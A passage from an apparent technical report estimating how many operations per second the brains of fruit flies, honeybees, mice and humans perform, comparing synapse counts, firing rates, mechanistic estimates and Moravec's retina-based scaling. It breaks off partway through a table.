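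Human totals depend even more on extrapolation. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) takes a density of 0.7 synapses per cubic micrometre from earlier anatomical work. In a human cortex of about 475 cubic centimetres, that density implies 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or 17,500 per neuron. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a similar density, 0.66, and assumes it is uniform across the cortex. Direct surveys of human tissue can't yet replace such assumptions. *A single-synapse resolution survey of PSD95-positive synapses in twenty human brain regions*, for example, covers only synapses that contain the protein PSD95.

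Estimates for the whole human brain usually range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith uses the same range. The low end is probably too low, because it is less than a third of Lennie's figure for the cortex alone.

### Recorded firing rates

Firing rates are the weakest of the inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have to infer an average from the neurons they can record, and that sample is biased because experimenters using electrodes find neurons by their spikes and usually miss silent ones.

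*Neuron firing rates in humans*, a review by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons are so quiet that recordings miss them. This would make many published average firing rates about ten times too high. Popular accounts often say that neurons fire about 100 times per second, and the review quotes an example from *MIT Technology Review*. Other informal sources give rates from less than 1 to 200 times per second, but AI Impacts gives them little weight because they cite no evidence.

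The popular figure mistakenly applies the peak rate of a busy neuron to every neuron all the time. Lennie notes that neurons in monkeys can reach 100 spikes per second for short periods while the animal performs a task. Early estimates of the brain's computing power typically assumed 10 to 100 spikes per second, and some went higher.

### How many spikes the cortex can afford

Lennie avoided the sampling problem by asking how many spikes the cortex has the energy to produce. After each spike, pumps in the cell's membrane use ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, to move ions back. Lennie took a detailed energy budget for rat neurons, adjusted it for the longer branches and more numerous synapses of human neurons, and estimated that a spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP. About half of that goes to the voltage changes that the spike causes in receiving cells, and a third to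 carrying the spike along the axon. Moving ions back accounts for 2.2 × 10⁹ of the total.

The next step is the supply. Brain scans show how much glucose the human cortex uses, which implies 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute. Experiments that switch off the pumps show that they take about half, or 1.7 × 10²¹. Most of this goes on keeping cells at their resting voltage, which costs 1.3 × 10²¹ whether or not they spike. That leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ per minute for spikes, or 6.5 × 10¹⁸ per second, for 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons:

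6.5 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

An average neuron in the human cortex would therefore spike about once every six seconds. Since some cells spike much faster, most must be nearly silent at any moment. If active neurons fire 50 times per second and the others not at all, only 1 in 312 can be active at a time.

The result is sensitive to its inputs, because the energy for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps used 10 per cent more energy in total, the amount left for spikes would rise by more than 40 per cent. Lennie tested this by setting five inputs at once to relatively extreme values, all of which either lowered the energy needed for spikes or raised the energy available. The rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, which is best read as an overestimate. On Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second across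 the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses, which rules out an average of 100.

The argument covers only the cortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons and accounts for 44 per cent of its energy use. Applying 0.1 to 1 spikes per second to the whole human brain assumes that synapses elsewhere receive spikes at about the same average rate.

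Estimates of human firing rates don't apply directly to mice. Lennie calculates that a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, while rat cortex uses three times as much glucose per gram as human cortex. These ratios suggest that a rodent's neurons could spike roughly ten times as often as a human's, or about 1.6 to 9 times per second. This estimate is crude because it ignores differences in resting energy use and in the number of neurons per gram of tissue. A range of 0.1 to 10 spikes per second for the mouse allows for the scaling being badly wrong.

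### Insect neurons that don't spike

Firing rates don't describe all insect neurons, because many, including photoreceptors and other cells in the visual system, signal without spikes. Their voltage changes smoothly, and the amount of neurotransmitter they release changes with it. This could affect a large part of the fly's brain, because about two-thirds of the neurons that lie wholly within the brain are in areas that process vision. A connectome doesn't label the non-spiking cells. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, suggests finding them with antibodies to molecules that only they carry.

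A computer simulating a non-spiking cell has to update the cell's smoothly changing voltage at intervals, so the number of updates per second is the closest equivalent to a firing rate. If 100 updates per second are enough to follow the voltage, each synapse of that cell takes as much computation as one that receives 100 spikes per second. A range of 1 to 100 spikes or updates per second therefore covers brains from those with sparsely spiking cells to those in which every cell signals smoothly, though both ends of the range are assumptions.

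### Spikes through synapses per second

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Spikes (or updates) per second at each synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 1.4 × 10⁵ (Dorkenwald and colleagues); range 1.2 to 2.0 × 10⁵, the high end from Raji and Potter | 5 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10⁸ pairs (Dorkenwald and colleagues; Berg and colleagues) | 1 to 100, assumed |
| Honeybee | 8.1 × 10⁵ in workers, 1.15 × 10⁶ in drones (*Arthropod spatial cognition*) | 8 × 10⁸ to 7 × 10⁹ pairs, scaled from the fly | 1 to 100, assumed |
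| Mouse | 5 to 7 × 10⁷, depending on strain (*The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain*) | 10¹¹ to 10¹², from densities in Santuy and colleagues | 0.1 to 10, loosely scaled from Lennie |
| Human | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ (Azevedo and colleagues); range 6.1 to 9.9 × 10¹⁰ (Goriely) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 0.1 to 1, from Lennie's figures for the cortex |

Multiplying the two low values for each animal, and then the two high ones, gives the number of spikes through synapses per second:

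| Animal | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 5 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Honeybee | 8 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Mouse | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| Human | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |

The human range is the narrowest, at a factor of 100, even though the fly is the only one of the three with a connectome. Lennie's energy argument limits the human firing rate to within about a factor of ten, and no equivalent argument exists for the fly. For the mouse, too, the firing rate contributes more of the uncertainty than the synapse count.

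Estimates of how many spikes pass through synapses in the human cortex depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. With Lennie's 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, a rate of 0.16 spikes per second gives about 5 × 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second, and 0.94 gives 3 × 10¹⁴. The popular figure of 100 gives 3 × 10¹⁶, about 600 times the first result.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate can also give the wrong total if busy neurons have unusually many or few synapses. Suppose one neuron sends spikes to 1,000 synapses once per second, and another sends them to 9,000 synapses once every ten seconds. Together they send 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 spikes through synapses per second. But the pair has 10,000 synapses and an average rate of 0.55 spikes per second, which multiply to 5,500, almost three times too many. Correcting for this in a real brain would require firing rates and synapse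 counts for the same neurons, across the whole brain.

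## From spikes to operations: estimates built up from the brain's parts

Spikes through synapses per second turn into FLOP/s once someone decides how many operations each event costs. Carlsmith calls this approach the mechanistic method, and most published estimates of the brain's computing power use some form of it. The hard part is deciding which of a cell's many processes to count. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces the signals can ignore most of the chemistry behind them. This leads to a sum of four terms:

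total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signals

Synaptic transmission is the effect of an arriving spike on the receiving cell. Firing decisions are the steps by which a cell turns its inputs into spikes. Learning covers lasting changes to either process, and the last term covers neuromodulators, glia, gap junctions and everything else.

### What one spike at one synapse costs

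The low figure is one FLOP, for adding the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. A more realistic program would also draw a random number for each spike to decide whether the synapse releases neurotransmitter. Christiano thought this would take little computation, and most network models leave it out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

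A single addition also leaves out the gradual rise and fall of the voltage change. The effects of two spikes that arrive 5 milliseconds apart can overlap, and the overlap may decide whether the cell reaches its threshold. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar considers this time course central to what a synapse does. In 2010 he allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for a response lasting 20 milliseconds, which he modelled as a second-order filter. A program can represent such a filter as two numbers that decay at each step. One multiplication per number each millisecond would come to 40 over 20 milliseconds, though Carlsmith wasn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind.

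A program can often get the same result with fewer operations. If many of a cell's synapses share one time course, their responses add up, so the program can keep a single decaying total for the group, and each new spike again requires one addition. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that models could either summarise the time course fairly easily or omit it. Carlsmith set his high figure at 100 FLOPs per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for unidentified complications. With 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second, at 1 to 100 FLOPs each, synaptic transmission in a human brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

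### What it costs to decide when a neuron spikes

Simulating a human brain's neurons takes roughly as much computation as simulating its synapses, even though there are more than a thousand synapses for every neuron. Most programs recompute a neuron's voltage at least 1,000 times a second, while a synapse needs updating only when it receives a spike, which may be only once every few seconds.

The cheapest common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage drifts back towards its resting level unless input pushes it up. At each time-step the program computes:

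new voltage = voltage + k × (resting voltage − voltage + input)

Here k is a fixed number, the length of the step divided by the time the cell takes to settle. The update takes four arithmetic operations and a comparison with the threshold. This matches the low end of Izhikevich's 2004 count for models of this type, 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give a wider range of 4 to 40. At 10 FLOPs per millisecond, simulating a cell takes 10⁴ FLOP/s.

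Izhikevich argued that the plain integrate-and-fire model can't reproduce even basic properties of cortical neurons, such as spiking more slowly as a steady input continues. His own model adds a second equation for the cell's recovery and takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond. It can produce bursts and many other spiking patterns, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that its behaviour can change with the length of the time-step. Running it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of FLOPs per millisecond, which removes most of its computational savings.

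The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the sodium and potassium channels that produce a neuron's spike. Izhikevich counted 120 FLOPs to advance the model by 0.1 milliseconds, which is 1,200 per millisecond, or 1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron.

For 100 billion neurons, Carlsmith gets about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with Izhikevich's model and 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley model. His low figure of 10¹³ assumes one very simple operation per cell every 10 milliseconds, as in an artificial neural network. He thinks the brain's tasks don't require a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every cell, partly because simpler models have predicted spikes fairly well. In one test, a simple model predicted 96 per cent of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds.

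Results on real cells are less impressive. In a review of experiments on cells in a dish, simplified models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. The experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do. It is also unclear how accurate a model needs to be. As Carlsmith points out, someone could predict a lot about a conversation from its common sounds and the timing of its turns without being able to say anything meaningful.

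Small circuits with a known job provide a better test, because researchers can check whether a model does it. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley models, which ignore the cell's shape, reproduce these rhythms well. Very different settings for the cells and synapses give nearly the same rhythm, so the exact values don't seem to matter much. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models still fail to capture its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

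### Events and time-steps

An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there, while a time-step program updates every synapse at every tick. With 1,000 ticks a second and one FLOP per update, the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses of a human brain require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in a time-step program, compared with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ in an event-driven one. The ratio between the two figures is the number of ticks per second divided by the firing rate, so event-driven programs save the most computation when neurons fire rarely.

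Updating a synapse at every time-step is worthwhile only if something there changes between spikes in a way that the program can't work out afterwards. Simple decay doesn't require it, because when the next spike arrives the program can calculate from the elapsed time how far a quantity has fallen. Carlsmith therefore counts no operations for synapses between spikes, while acknowledging that several experts count time-steps by default. Some large simulations combine the two methods, updating neurons every millisecond and synapses only when spikes arrive.

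The same reduction may be possible for neurons. Sarpeshkar seems to count 1,200 FLOPs, the amount needed to simulate one millisecond of a Hodgkin–Huxley cell, only when the cell spikes. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 100 billion cells would then need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁷. Christiano similarly suggested collecting a cell's inputs over an interval and then computing all the spikes it would have produced. But some networks of integrate-and-fire cells need time steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly, which would take 1,000 times as much computation as 1-millisecond steps.

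### An allowance for learning

An estimate that covers all of a brain's abilities has to include the computation needed for learning, because a brain can learn new tasks. Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation various candidates would need.

A Hebbian rule changes a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side of it, and takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to an error. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, so it roughly doubles the total. A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps keep new learning from erasing the old. Carlsmith guesses that this multiplies the computation by 2 to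 30. More elaborate methods, which also track how quickly the error's slope changes, would take far more computation, but he had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

Some forms of learning happen too rarely to require much computation. In adult mice, 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappeared over two weeks, and a similar share formed. If human synapses turned over at 5 per cent every two weeks, a brain with 10¹⁵ of them would replace about 4 × 10⁷ per second. Even if each synapse received only 0.1 spikes per second, the total would be 10¹⁴ spikes per second. Each replacement could therefore take a million FLOPs, and all of them together would still require less computation than one addition per spike.

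Carlsmith allowed from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse, a range several of his experts found reasonable. He also considered learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. If every synapse's learning variables need updating each millisecond, each FLOP per update adds 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to the estimate for a human brain. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

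### Signals that add little to the total

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals would add much to a total that already covers spikes and learning. He expects a signal to take little computation to model if it is slow, rare, or affects whole groups of cells. Neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules, tend to meet all three conditions. A neuron may need to fire several hundred spikes to release one packet, which then drifts through the space between cells and affects many of them. The electric fields around active neurons usually shift a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, whereas a resting cell needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold.

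Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so including them would at most roughly double the total if each one took as much computation to simulate as a neuron. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. This suggests that glia do less of the brain's computation, though a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

The argument is weakest for gap junctions. They pass current continuously, so a program may have to update each one at every time-step. If each chemical synapse receives one spike per second and the program takes 1,000 steps per second, gap junctions would need less computation in total than chemical synapses only if they were more than a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith left gap junctions out mainly because experts treat their role as minor.

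### Working through the fly, the mouse and the human

The table below applies these costs to all three animals. It uses the synapse counts and firing rates from the previous section, with 1.4 × 10⁵ neurons for the fly, 7 × 10⁷ for the mouse and 8.6 × 10¹⁰ for the human. All results are in FLOP/s.

| What the program computes | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron as an integrate-and-fire cell | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
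| Every neuron as a Hodgkin–Huxley cell | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses, 1 FLOP per spike | 5 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| Synapses, 100 FLOPs per spike | 5 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10¹² | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
| Every synapse each millisecond, 1 FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, 10 FLOPs | 5 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

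A whole-brain estimate needs one row for neurons and one for synapses. For a fly with 5 × 10⁷ synapses that each receive one spike per second, using integrate-and-fire neurons and one FLOP per spike gives a total of about 1.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the neurons. Switching to Hodgkin–Huxley neurons raises the total to 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about 120 times as much. Keeping the integrate-and-fire neurons but updating every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, at 10 FLOPs per update, gives 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 3,500 times the first total.

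For a mouse brain with 10¹¹ synapses and the same firing rate, the estimate starts at 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Modeling neurons as Hodgkin–Huxley cells multiplies that by about 100, and updating synapses frequently multiplies it by more than 12,000. For a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the estimate starts at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the same two changes multiply it by about 100 and 10,000, respectively.

In all three animals, the estimate depends most on how often the program updates the synapses. Going from one event per second to 10,000 updates per second multiplies the work at the synapses by 10,000, while going from 1 to 10 FLOPs per update multiplies it by only 10. The update rate makes less difference for a fly whose cells signal smoothly without spikes, because its synapses may need 100 updates per second anyway.

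Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a mouse is close to two of these rows. Hodgkin–Huxley cells alone would take 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and updating 10¹¹ synapses every millisecond at one FLOP each would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The simplest event-driven model would need about a hundredth of that.

Applying Carlsmith's low and high operation counts to the smaller brains, with learning included, gives roughly 6 × 10⁷ to 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the fly and 2 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10¹⁵ for the mouse. Both ranges span five orders of magnitude, one more than his range for a human, because the firing rates of flies and mice are less certain.

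### The dispute over dendrites

The models in the table all leave out dendrites and treat each neuron as a single point where its inputs meet. In a real cell, inputs that arrive close together on one dendritic branch can have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and channels in the branch can produce local spikes that never reach the soma. In one set of recordings from living animals, the dendrites had five to ten times as many spikes as the soma.

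Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to think that dendrites add little computation. Much of what they do is adding up a subset of the inputs and passing the total through a curve, called a non-linearity. Because a dendrite branches like a tree, a cell can't have more of these steps than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a cell that has 1,000 inputs, counting one FLOP for each addition and 10 for each non-linearity. Treated as a single point with one non-linearity, the cell takes 1,010 FLOPs. Dividing the inputs among 10 branches, each with its own non-linearity, raises the total to 1,120. Even one branch per input would take only about 11 times as many FLOPs as the single point.

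The comparison assumes that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. In an event-driven program, the branches matter much more. If each input receives one spike per second, only one spike arrives per millisecond, so the point cell needs about 11 FLOPs per millisecond, 10 of them for its non-linearity. A cell with 100 branches, each recomputed every millisecond, needs about 1,100. That is a hundred times as many, but still slightly fewer than a Hodgkin–Huxley cell needs, so Carlsmith's high figure for firing decisions would cover it.

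The main evidence for much higher estimates came in 2020, when Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one large pyramidal cell from the rat cortex. They fed random spikes to the model's synapses, and the networks had to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. Only a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer matched the model accurately, accounting for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage at the soma.

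When they removed the currents that flow through NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from one known mechanism in the dendrites rather than from biological detail in general.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the large network needs. Its first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time-steps in 128 channels, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-and-add operations per millisecond. The other six layers together take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. The total is about 10 million per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a single neuron, counting each multiply-and-add as two FLOPs. For 100 billion neurons, this comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the figure for Hodgkin–Huxley cells.

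There are good reasons to expect a lower number:

- The result is an upper limit, because a smaller network might do as well. Beniaguev and colleagues thought this likely and released their data so that others could look for one.
- Most of the first layer's inputs are zero at any moment, since each synapse seldom receives a spike. Skipping the zeros would remove nearly all of that layer's work, or about 60 per cent of the total.
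- The network imitates a large cortical cell. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have comparatively few synapses. Charging the full price only for the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
- The brain may not depend on the exact timing of each spike, which the network had to predict.

Together, these points might lower the figure by one or two orders of magnitude, unless someone finds a much smaller network. The figure could also be too low, because the network was trained on a model of a cell, and the real cell may do more than the model.

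The deeper disagreement is over what a good imitation of a neuron shows about the neuron's own computing power. A network may need billions of operations per second to predict a cell's spikes even if the cell's job could be done with fewer. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, as Carlsmith notes, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. To get around this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron a task the network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models miss a great deal. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

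Other work suggests that imitating a neuron takes only modest computation. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the responses of a detailed pyramidal cell model, compared with 82 per cent for a one-layer network. That study measured average firing rates, which are easier to predict than the exact timing of spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that two to five compartments are probably enough in many situations, but they cite Carlsmith's report for this, so it isn't independent support.

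### Why the published figures disagree

Most mechanistic estimates for the human brain multiply the same three numbers. Carlsmith's survey of earlier work includes estimates by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), Bostrom (1998), Kurzweil (1999 and 2005), Sarpeshkar (2010) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). Breaking each estimate into its factors shows where they differ.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Operations per spike | Published total per second |
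|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10¹³ | 10 | 1/64 | 10¹² |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 or 1,000 | 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁹ |
| Sarpeshkar | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 50 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The units differ from row to row. Freitas counted each spike as one bit and 64 bits as one operation, and Bostrom counted each spike as five bits. Several authors also rounded their totals.

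Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ is high mainly because he assumed a high firing rate. He reasoned that a connection needs five milliseconds to reset, so it can work 200 times a second, and then assumed that all 10¹⁴ connections do so constantly. At Lennie's firing rates, the same connections would carry only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second.

Kurzweil's upper bound for simulating an individual's personality, 10¹⁹, allows 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions in the dendrites. With the lower firing rates, the same allowance gives only 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, which is within Carlsmith's range. The 10¹⁹ figure therefore depends at least as much on an outdated firing rate as on his view about dendrites.

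In 2015, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10²¹ FLOP/s by counting possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the cell. Divided among 100 billion neurons, this is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, half the computation required by the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained five years later. The two estimates are close, but both depend on the assumption that the brain needs the same operations for its work as are needed to describe a dendrite.

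A more recent estimate is high for a different reason. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, calculate a maximum of either 1.72 × 10¹⁸ or 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the human brain, depending on the method. One method counts N − 1 operations for each spike a neuron sends, where N is the number of synapses feeding that neuron. Dividing 1.72 × 10¹⁸ by 86 billion neurons gives 2 × 10⁷ operations per neuron per second. To reach that, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would have to spike 2,000 times a second, compared with about once a second in Lennie's highest average for the cortex.

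Ma and Guo's other method starts from the brain's memory, which they estimate at up to 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, more than 7,000 times the largest earlier estimate they cite. The results of both methods are better read as theoretical peaks than as the computing power a brain uses.

Collins gives two estimates for each insect, which differ by a factor of about a million. For the fly, he multiplies 135,000 neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second to get about 10⁹ FLOP/s. The same method gives 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the honeybee. Collins considers the simple cell model behind these figures too crude, so he multiplies both by 1.2 × 10⁶, the FLOP/s needed to simulate one Hodgkin–Huxley cell. This gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the fly and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ for the honeybee.

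Multiplying these two numbers is a mistake, because the first already counts events per second across the whole brain, and the second is the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron. The second should be multiplied by the number of neurons. For the fly, 135,000 × 1.2 × 10⁶ is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and for a honeybee worker with 810,000 neurons it is about 10¹². Collins wanted models that divide each cell into many compartments, which would need more computation. But the fly estimate would reach 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only if every neuron had about 7,400 compartments, each needing as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley cell.

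### How far the method could overshoot

Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range for matching the human brain's performance, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. He puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, and he says he chose the ends of the range without a strict principle. Agreement among earlier estimates adds little support, because nearly all of them use the same method and would share any flaw in it.

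He also thinks the reasons for a lower estimate are stronger than those for a higher one. One reason is that the brain may use many neurons to represent a single quantity, perhaps because individual neurons are unreliable. A study of local networks with thousands of neurons found that about ten variables could describe most of their activity. A chip wouldn't have to compensate for unreliable neurons, so it might need to compute only those ten variables.

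Counting operations part by part could also badly overrate a chip. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times its real rating. Something similar happened when enthusiasts simulated the 6502 microprocessor transistor by transistor. Their version ran at a thousandth of the original's speed on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster, so it took roughly a million clock cycles to simulate one cycle of the original.

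Nobody knows whether synapses and spikes are more like a chip's transistors or its arithmetic operations. If they are like transistors, the brain's useful work could take far fewer operations than these counts suggest. But Carlsmith warns that the method can also underestimate the operations needed if a model built from synapses and spikes leaves out something the brain's tasks depend on.

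## Estimates scaled up from the retina and the visual cortex

A functional estimate avoids the question of whether synapses are more like transistors or arithmetic operations. It starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer program already does, and counts the program's operations instead of the tissue's:

operations per second for the brain = operations per second for the program × (size of the brain ÷ size of the part)

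Researchers can measure a program's operations by running it on a real machine. It is harder to show that the program does everything the retina or visual cortex does, and to decide whether to scale the estimate up by mass, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use.

### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, suits this method because biologists understand its function better than that of most brain tissue. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. According to *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), each axon signals a difference in brightness in one patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion). The retina seems to process about ten million-point images per second.

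Robot vision programs also detect edges and motion, and Moravec found that they take about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes:

10⁶ points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The figure of ten images per second comes from the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. Carlsmith notes that Moravec knew people can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 instead would make the estimate five times as large.

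Moravec put the mass of the retina at 0.02 grams, which gives 50,000 MIPS per gram. At that rate, a 1,500-gram human brain would need 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), he calls this a "risky extrapolation" that has to be used until something better is found.

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second works out to only 1,000 per neuron for a brain with 100 billion neurons. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

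The method's main advantage is that it accounts for mechanisms nobody has identified. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Paul Hughes objected that Moravec treated neurons as simple switches and ignored the structures inside them. Moravec replied that his comparison started from the whole retina, so a program that produces the same results as the retina has matched the contribution of every mechanism inside it, known or unknown. This reply works only if the program actually produces the same results.

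### Ratings for a mouse and an insect

At 50,000 MIPS per gram, a mouse brain of about 0.4 grams would need 20,000 MIPS. An insect brain of about a milligram, roughly the size of a honeybee's, would need 50. Moravec's own ratings, which he gave in several places, don't all follow this rate:

| Animal | Moravec's rating in MIPS | Brain mass implied by 50,000 MIPS per gram |
|---|---|---|
| Insect | 1, 10 or 100 | 0.02, 0.2 or 2 milligrams |
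| Guppy | 1,000 | 20 milligrams |
| Lizard | 5,000 | 0.1 grams |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2 grams |
| Monkey | 5 million | 100 grams |
| Human | 100 million | 2,000 grams |

The mouse rating is five times what the mouse's brain mass would give. Moravec probably used a rounded ratio, because he wrote in the peer commentary that human brains are 1,000 times as large as mouse brains, while the masses used here differ by a factor of 3,750. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* also gives 50,000 MIPS for a rat's brain, which it puts at one gram. That is half the mouse's rating.

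The three insect ratings have different origins. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec refers to 1 MIPS as insect brainpower without deriving it. The 100 MIPS rating is for a housefly, whose 100,000 neurons he multiplied by 1,000 instructions per second each. The 10 MIPS rating fits a comparison of behaviour. Robots with that much computing power could just about follow a few chosen landmarks, and a shifted marker or a blocked corridor confused them. Moravec likened them to ants trapped on a circular scent trail and moths circling a streetlight. But a robot that fails like a moth can't necessarily do everything else a moth does, such as fly.

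Moravec also wrote that personal computers in 1999 matched insect nervous systems but fell short of a goldfish's 0.1-gram brain. By his account, research robots and AI programs had about 500 MIPS by 1998, so the statement holds for all three of his insect ratings and for the 50 MIPS implied by mass, but not under every way of scaling up from the retina.

### Mass, neurons, synapses or energy

The table below scales up the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina in five ways, with all results in MIPS. The retina's properties come from Carlsmith's survey. The neuron and synapse counts for the three brains are the ones used earlier, with a honeybee worker as the insect.

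| Basis for scaling | Rate taken from the retina | Honeybee | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, with a 0.02-gram retina | 50,000 MIPS per gram | 50 | 20,000 | 7.5 × 10⁷ |
| Mass, with a 0.4-gram retina | 2,500 MIPS per gram | 2.5 | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁶ |
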